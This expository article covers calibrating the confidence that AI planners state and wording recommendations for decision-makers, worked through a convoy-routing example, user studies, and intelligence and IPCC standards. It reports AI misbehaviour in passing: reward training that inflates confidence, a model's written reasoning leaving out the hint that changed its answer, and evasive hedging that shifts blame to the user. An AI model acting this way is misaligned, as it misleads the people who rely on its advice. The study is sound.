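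Unfamiliar tasks make calibration worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a measure that combined agreement with stated confidence. The measure's expected calibration error was 18 points on familiar kinds of question and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced these to 10 and 18, so the error was still nearly twice as large on unfamiliar questions. In two *OWE-Bench* tasks, the hidden cases came from new machines or new regions. The models predicted a drop of 15 to 18 points on these cases, but the actual drop was 67 to 70.

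### What training does to calibration

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage its probabilities are fairly well calibrated. Developers then train it to be helpful, usually with a reward model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that this stage damages calibration, partly because reward models often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to benchmarks as another cause, since most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer and so reward guessing. Models trained to be helpful are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, which makes a planner's confidence in its own plan less reliable.

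Training that rewards only correct answers has a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked a small model, Qwen3-8B, through such training. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98% and varied less from question to question. If every plan comes with a confidence figure near 98%, the user can't tell which plans are risky.

The damage is avoidable. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added a reward for calibration, which substantially improved the confidence figures while accuracy stayed high. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) trained confidence on versions of each problem with different pieces of evidence missing, so that the stated confidence depended on the evidence available. A buyer of a planning system can reasonably ask whether its developer did anything similar.

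### A good forecasting record

AI forecasts of world events are much better calibrated than these results suggest. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Metaculus uses a proper scoring rule, so exaggerated probabilities would have lowered the bots' scores.

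The combined forecast of ten selected bots tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points. The bots also do far more than ask a model for a number. According to Metaculus, the winner of the spring 2026 tournament ran several searches in parallel and combined forecasts from multiple runs. The bots' results therefore do not justify the same trust in a planner that writes "90%" once, at the end of a recommendation.

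The questions differ too. A typical one was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Other people chose the questions, the answers were known within months, and the forecasts did not affect what happened.

### Why the record may not cover the chosen plan

Choosing the top-scoring plan doesn't worsen calibration if each stated probability already accounts for every difference between the plans. Shrinking estimates toward a prior achieves this when the prior is right. An ordinary calibration record can't show whether the probabilities meet this condition, because it averages over different kinds of plans.

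Suppose a planner has given 1,000 plans a 90% chance of success, and 900 of them succeeded, so its stated confidence matched its overall success rate. Of those plans, 950 were familiar and succeeded 92% of the time, while 50 were unusual and succeeded 52% of the time. The planner then searches harder, and half the plans it recommends at 90% are unusual. Their overall success rate is now 72%. If all of them are unusual, it is 52%. The rate falls because the harder search finds more unusual plans, even though the planner assigns probabilities the same way as before.

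The stated confidence may also repeat the score that led the search to select the plan, in which case it is inflated by the optimizer's curse. In Cole and colleagues' study, agents that knew their test scores overestimated their hidden scores by 18.5 points. This was hardly better than copying the test score, which would have given an overestimate of 20.4 points.

Picking the best of eight attempts by test score still raised the hidden score by 6.4 points, about half of what a perfect choice would have gained. But this worked less well on tasks where the test scores were most inflated, which are the tasks where a planner needs it most.

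Training a model on outcomes does not make its stated confidence fully reliable. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent rewarded for accurate confidence became better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but did not learn to predict which attempts at a task would fail. A convoy planner with that skill could warn that mountain missions often go wrong, but could not tell which of four routes to take.

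### Whether the caveats reflect the reasoning

A model may list sensible caveats that have no effect on its confidence. In half of Cole and colleagues' runs, the model named the risk that its work would not carry over to new cases, but it overestimated its scores as much in those runs as in the others. Kaddour and colleagues describe a model that put the chance of success at 45% because a programmer would need to know an exact setting. It raised the estimate to 82% when shown a plausible piece of code, but the code failed.

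A model's explanation can also omit what influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. However, Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions to accept or refuse contracts were consistent with their stated confidence, so stated confidence is at least related to what a model does.

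Staff can test a caveat by changing the assumption and running the planner again. Suppose a hospital needs 70 pallets, and the planner recommends the river with 90% confidence, "assuming that fuel is available". In a fuel shortage, the river delivers only 68. The staff writes two briefs that differ only in the chance of a shortage, which is 1% in one and 30% in the other. Both briefs mention fuel, so the mention alone can't explain a difference in the planner's answers.

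If the planner recommends the river with 90% confidence under the first brief, its confidence in that plan should fall to about 64% under the second, because the plan fails in every shortage. Preferably, the planner should switch to the coast road, which delivers at least 70 in all three conditions. If it still recommends the river at 87%, the caveat has had little effect on its advice.

A language model's answers vary, so each brief needs many runs. If stated confidence has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, then with 20 runs of each brief, the difference in mean confidence between two briefs has a standard error of about 3 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall of 26 points but not one of 3.

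The staff should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the routes, and details the caveats leave out, such as the departure time. If listing the river route last changes the recommendation, the written reasons are incomplete. The test shows only what the recommendation depends on, so an assumption that drives the plan and appears in the caveats can still be false.

### Recalibrating on past plans

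An organization with a record of past recommendations can correct the stated figures as follows.

1. Define success before the outcome is known, for example "at least 70 pallets by the deadline".
2. Save the confidence stated for each recommended plan, with the model version and the exact question.
3. Include every recommendation, and record separately those that nobody carried out.
4. Fit a correction on the older plans and check its Brier score on the newer ones.
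5. Compare that score with the score from always stating the past success rate. If the correction does no better, report the success rate instead.
6. Start a new record when the model, the question or the kind of plan changes.

A common correction is Platt scaling, which works with the logarithm of the odds:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds.

The past plans determine a and b. If a is −0.3 and b is 0.5, a stated 60% becomes 48%, 90% becomes 69% and 99% becomes 88%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from looking for bugs. But when b is positive, the correction keeps the plans in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve the ranking if a model ranks good and bad plans almost at random.

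A small record of past plans allows very little correction of a model's stated confidence. If 7 of 10 plans succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 35% to 93%. If 280 of 400 succeeded, it is 65% to 74%. Values of a and b fitted to only ten plans would mostly reflect chance.

An organization with results from only a few plans can shrink its own success rate toward that of comparable plans elsewhere. Suppose similar planners succeeded 65% of the time when they stated 90% confidence, and the staff gives that figure the weight of ten plans. If the organization's own planner has succeeded in 3 of the 5 plans for which it stated 90%, the corrected figure is (6.5 + 3)/15, or 63%. As with any prior, the staff has to set the weight in advance.

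Each trip can also provide more evidence if the planner forecasts when the convoy will reach the junction, how much fuel it will use and how many trucks will break down. Checking these forecasts reveals general overconfidence quickly, though they are not independent and do not test the choice of route. Replaying old decisions provides more cases, but the decisions must date from after the model's training data ends, because the model may have read how earlier ones turned out.

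If no comparable record exists, the planner should leave out the model's confidence percentage. It can still give the break-even probability, for example "The pass is better than the coast road only if the chance of a landslide is below 18%." This threshold does not depend on the model's confidence, and a commander can compare it with what local drivers know.

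## Writing the recommendation so that readers use it well

A corrected score or a break-even probability helps only if the commander notices and understands it in the time available. So someone has to decide what a recommendation includes, in what order, and whether it expresses chances in words or numbers. Psychologists have tested some of these choices, and climate scientists and intelligence agencies have written rules for others.

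### The parts of a recommendation

A recommendation needs six parts, in this order:

1. The choice and its strongest rival, so that the commander knows which comparison to question.
2. A corrected range in place of the simulator's score.
3. The basis of the estimate, including how many past trips it uses and which figures are people's guesses.
4. The assumptions that would reverse the choice if they were false, with a break-even probability where there is one.
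5. The signs that should trigger a change of plan, and the last point at which the convoy can still change.
6. What nobody examined.

The choice comes first because a busy reader may read nothing else. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually called ICD 203, similarly requires US intelligence reports to start with a clear main message. Analysts must also assess plausible alternatives, state the assumptions their argument depends on, explain what follows if those are wrong, and name the indicators that would change their judgment.

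The range takes the most care because a corrected score, such as 84 pallets for the river, is an average over many trips, but the commander is sending one convoy. If the standard deviation between trips is 20 pallets, as in the shrinkage example, a single trip can easily deliver well below the average.

Suppose dispatchers estimate a 10% chance of a flood and a 5% chance of a fuel shortage, and the convoy can choose at the town between the river and the coast road, as in the earlier adjustable plan. The next table uses the corrected scores for normal conditions and treats the flood and shortage scores as exact averages.

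| Plan | Average delivery | Chance of at least 70 pallets | One trip in ten delivers less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| River, or coast road if fuel is short | 82 | 73% | 56 |
| Rail | 81 | 70% | 53 |
| Coast road | 79 | 66% | 53 |

The plans differ less than their raw scores do, and none guarantees 70 pallets. The coast road's figure of 70 pallets in a flood is also an average, so about half of flood trips would deliver less. A hospital that must have at least 70 would need a reserve or a second convoy, whichever route the first one takes.

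### The chance of success and confidence in the model

Two routes could each have an estimated 73% chance of delivering at least 70 pallets, with one estimate based on 400 past trips and the other, for the river route, based on only 16. The river estimate is much less certain. The river's true average in normal conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 91 pallets, which puts its chance of delivering at least 70 between about 63% and 81%.

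Even that range covers only uncertainty from the small number of trips. The planner has to describe in words any doubt about what the simulator leaves out, such as queues at the river docks.

Readers can easily confuse the chance of success with confidence in the model. Someone who sees "73% likely, low confidence" may lower the chance to 60%, although low confidence in a corrected figure means the true chance could be higher or lower. To prevent this confusion, ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. A planner that followed this rule would write: "There is about a 73% chance that at least 70 pallets will arrive. Confidence in this figure is low, because only 16 past trips used the river."

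In a statement of confidence, the reason after "because" is essential. The US National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs among those that used confidence language without explaining it. The estimate was badly wrong, and in 2004 Congress called for reviews of whether intelligence reports properly express their uncertainty.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also uses separate scales for probability and confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out both scales. The IPCC's probability words differ from the American ones.

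| Term (IPCC / ICD 203, where they differ) | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

A planner whose readers come from several organizations can't assume that they define words like "likely" the same way. An American intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

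The IPCC rates confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading the level as a probability. They also expect authors to have high confidence before they state a probability for an event. The American standard, ICD 203, has no such condition. It suits a convoy better, because the commander has to choose today, and a 73% based on 16 trips is still more useful than no figure.

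Two of the IPCC's other rules would improve most recommendations. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, so a planner with no data on ambushes should say so instead of putting the chance at 50%. Experts also tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of a system, so authors should estimate how much it matters and, where they can, the chance of a result outside the stated range.

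Even specialists find it hard to keep the scales apart. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear.

### Words, numbers or both

In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) tested five of the IPCC's phrases for probability on 200 people in the UK. Participants drew lottery tickets that paid 200 pence if they won, and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Of the participants, 149 saw the chance of winning in words, such as "likely", and the other 51 saw it as a number, such as 75%.

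The people who saw words later translated them into numbers. Their answers for "likely" averaged 69% but ranged from 25% to 100%. Their answers for "exceptionally unlikely", which the IPCC defines as at most 1%, averaged 10% and went as high as 95%.

Describing the chance of winning in words also made people value some tickets less. Those who read "likely" as about 75% asked for 23 pence less than people who saw "75%", and at an even chance the gap was 14 pence. So defining a word may not remove its effect, even when readers understand the definition correctly. The evidence is modest, since the experiment found no clear effect at 1%, 25% or 99%, and the simple comparisons between the groups fell short of the usual standard of significance. People who saw numbers didn't value tickets rationally either. They asked for 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning, which is worth 2 pence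 on average.

Many organizations print a numerical range beside each probability word to make its meaning clearer, and experiments by David Budescu and colleagues found that this improves understanding. However, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2023) compared words, numbers and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers conveyed the intended probability better than words did, and adding words to the numbers gave no further advantage. Organizations that insist on words can choose them based on how people use them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) presents scales built this way, which readers understood better than the IPCC's scale or those of US and British intelligence.

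The case for numbers is weaker for some readers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) points out that people with poor number skills often misinterpret numbers. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes a 2025 study in which trained intelligence analysts responded slightly more to differences in wording than to differences in a visual display, but were inconsistent with both.

Describing a probability in words can also imply advice. "There is some chance of a flood" and "a flood is doubtful" could both mean 20%, but only the first encourages preparation. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities convey implied recommendations more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers do the reverse. A planner should therefore state its advice explicitly and give the probability as a number. Mastrandrea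 and colleagues suggest giving the probabilities of both outcomes, because people see a 10% chance of dying as worse than a 90% chance of surviving. For the convoy, the planner would report a 73% chance of at least 70 pallets and a 27% chance of fewer.

### How readers respond to stated confidence

High stated confidence persuades people even when the advice is wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer, stated with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the system to be right on ten puzzles. Its confidence was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one on eight puzzles, the reverse on seven, and medium on five.

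| | Confidence matched the answer | Confidence was the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |

When wrong advice came with high confidence, people gave up roughly 46 correct answers for every 100 they kept. When it came with low confidence, they gave up about 14. But when right advice came with low confidence, people stuck to a wrong answer about six times as often as they accepted the right one.

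The 20-point gain is close to a best case, because real planners will sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. Every participant also saw the same puzzles with the same advice in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gain.

Giving people probabilities helped less in a more realistic test. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people identified plants and animals with the help of a real image-recognition model. People who saw the model's probability for each label were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only its ranking. But the model's own top choice was right 59% of the time. The probabilities did not make people significantly more confident, and people who knew more about the subject became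 appropriately less confident.

More detail about uncertainty is not always better. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025), 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students received diagnostic advice with no information about its uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both amounts gave participants a more accurate understanding of the system and improved their mental workload, and these changes were linked to more appropriate reliance. The larger amount did not make the system seem more transparent, and Jaki and colleagues recommend the moderate one. Length is a separate risk, because *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites evidence that longer explanations from language models make users more confident whether or not the answer is right.

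Experiments disagree about whether the source of the uncertainty matters. In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 people predicted health insurance costs with AI advice. Participants relied less on advice that attributed its uncertainty to randomness in the data or to limits in the AI's knowledge than on advice that mentioned no uncertainty. The reduction was larger when the advice cited randomness.

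For many decisions, readers should rely less on the planner when its uncertainty comes from limited data than when it comes from randomness. If trucks break down at random, the commander can't predict breakdowns any better than the planner can, so randomness is no reason to ignore its advice. But if the planner has seen only 16 river trips and the commander has made 200, the commander's own judgment deserves much more weight.

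Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, found no such difference in two experiments on house prices, each with 80 people. They measured what fraction of the way people moved from their first guess to the midpoint of the AI's range. People moved less when the uncertainty was greater, but its source made no significant difference. The first experiment showed a weak trend in the opposite direction to Asrzad and colleagues' result, with limited knowledge reducing reliance more as the range widened (p = 0.08). The tasks differed, and Holstein and colleagues' participants had to pass a test on the kind of uncertainty they would see. Until somebody resolves the conflict, a planner shouldn't count on readers to draw the right conclusion from the source of the uncertainty alone. It can tell them directly, "If you know the river well, trust your own estimate over ours."

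In the house-price experiments, people moved less toward the midpoint of the AI's range when their first guess fell inside it. A wider range is more likely to contain the guess, so a commander who expects 95 pallets could read "between 56 and 100" as agreement. The chance of reaching a stated number of pallets is harder to misread this way.

Most of these participants were members of the public with plenty of time and only small payments at stake. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) adds that many experiments force people to accept or reject advice, whereas clinicians often adapt it. The effects will therefore probably differ in size for trained staff under time pressure, but confident advice may well still sway them, and pressure could even strengthen its influence. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) found that people planning trips relied on AI more, and less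 appropriately, when the task was complex and uncertain.

Even trained people can misread uncertain information. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard after receiving conflicting signals about the approaching aircraft during a skirmish.

An organization can test its own format in an exercise by giving half the staff one version of a recommendation and half another. Some recommendations would be wrong on purpose, because those are the informative cases. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* compared decimal numbers with traffic-light colors among 104 people and found that workload was similar, but performance differed when the system made errors.

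### Trust and blame

Evidence suggests that whether a planner loses users' trust by admitting doubt depends on the kind of doubt. In a review of 48 studies of science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that the harm came mostly from reports of experts disagreeing. Other kinds of uncertainty usually had no effect on trust or a positive one. So telling users "our methods disagree" may reduce their trust more than telling them "rail is better if a fuel shortage is likely", although both describe the same result.

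Disclosing uncertainty can even help trust. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), an earlier report on the 240-person insurance study, found that trust was higher when people saw that uncertainty was low than when they saw only the prediction. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2020 study in which users lost less trust after a failure if the system had disclosed its uncertainty beforehand. That matters for a planner that will make many recommendations, because some will turn out badly.

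Overstating confidence is still tempting. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale), although the system was wrong half the time. A developer who optimized a planner only for user ratings could easily end up raising its stated confidence.

Excessive hedging also protects the developer. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research showing that vague words let forecasters keep their credibility after a mistake. If a planner writes that the river "may be suitable" and the convoy fails, the planner's statement was not false, and responsibility for the decision falls on the commander. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. ICD 203 forbids analysts from avoiding difficult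 judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong.

*Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* argues that people interpret a language model's hedges as beliefs about the world, when they may be a product of training that rewarded cautious phrasing. A useful test of a hedge is whether any result could count against it. Unlike "outcomes may vary", a statement such as "a 73% chance of at least 70 pallets" passes this test, because results over many recommendations can show that the probability was too high or too low.

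### Legal duties to disclose limits

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to supply instructions that state a system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much. These duties concern instructions and design, so a developer might meet them even if a particular recommendation left out the 16 trips.

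The high-risk class includes many AI medical devices and systems that dispatch emergency services. A planner for ordinary freight would usually fall outside it, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, or a year later for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both dates, so developers need to check which dates now apply.

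US law exempts some clinical software from medical-device rules if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. In 2022 guidance, since revised, the Food and Drug Administration said that doctors lack the time for such a review in critical, time-sensitive decisions. By that reasoning, a planner for septic shock would not qualify. In 2024 the agency and its counterparts in Canada and the UK published nonbinding principles that encourage developers to tell users about a device's performance, its limitations and gaps in its data.

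Defense policy is less specific about recommendations. The US Defense Department's 2020 AI principles call for systems that the relevant staff understand, with methods and data sources that others can audit. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it doesn't cover software that only recommends supply routes. ICD 203, which ODNI reapproved in 2023 according to *IC Analytic Standards*, applies to intelligence reports. It would cover an intelligence agency's threat assessment even if an AI system wrote the draft, but not the convoy's route recommendation. A buyer who wants all six parts in every recommendation should therefore require them in the contract.

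### The convoy recommendation

With the figures above, the finished recommendation could read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Choice | Drive to the town and take the river from there. Rail is a close second. |
| What to expect | There is about a 73% chance that at least 70 pallets will arrive and a 27% chance of fewer. One trip in ten would deliver fewer than 56. The average is 82 pallets, compared with 81 by rail. |
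| Basis | The figures come from a simulator, corrected for small samples. Confidence in them is low, because only 16 past trips used the river. Dispatchers estimated the chances of a flood (10%) and a fuel shortage (5%). |
| What would reverse the choice | Choose rail if you think the chance of a fuel shortage is above 29%, or if river crews expect an average below 82 pallets in normal conditions. |
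| When to change the plan | The fuel officer will report before the convoy leaves the town. If fuel is short, take the coast road. The convoy can't switch after that. |
| Not examined | Ambushes, queues at the river docks, and a flood and fuel shortage together. The mountain pass scored highest, at 95 pallets, but we rejected it because the simulator ignores stalled trucks, which would block its single lane. |

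An overconfident version would be much shorter:

> We recommend the mountain pass. Our AI compared thousands of plans, and this one delivers 95 pallets, 7 more than any other route. Confidence is 98%.

A uselessly hedged version might read:

> Several routes may be viable, depending on conditions. The river could perform well, although outcomes may vary and unexpected events are possible. Commanders should consider all relevant factors and use their own judgment.

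| | Overconfident version | Hedged version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The route with the most inflated score | None | River, with rail as the rival to check |
| Figures | A raw score based on four trips, which the wide search makes less reliable | None | A corrected average, a chance of success and a bad case |
| Confidence | 98%, which could mean the chance of success or trust in the simulator | "May" and "could", which fit any plan | A label and a reason, separate from the chance of success |
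| Use of local knowledge | No opening for it | "All relevant factors", with none named | Two questions that officers and river crews can answer |
| If the plan fails | The commander had no warning | The commander takes the blame | The record shows which risks the commander accepted |

The full version also has a weakness, because the words "confidence is low" can lead people to reject good advice, as the puzzle experiment showed. The next row of the recommendation therefore suggests that the commander address the doubt by asking the river crews how much they usually deliver. If they say about 85 pallets, the commander has a reason independent of the simulator to take the river.
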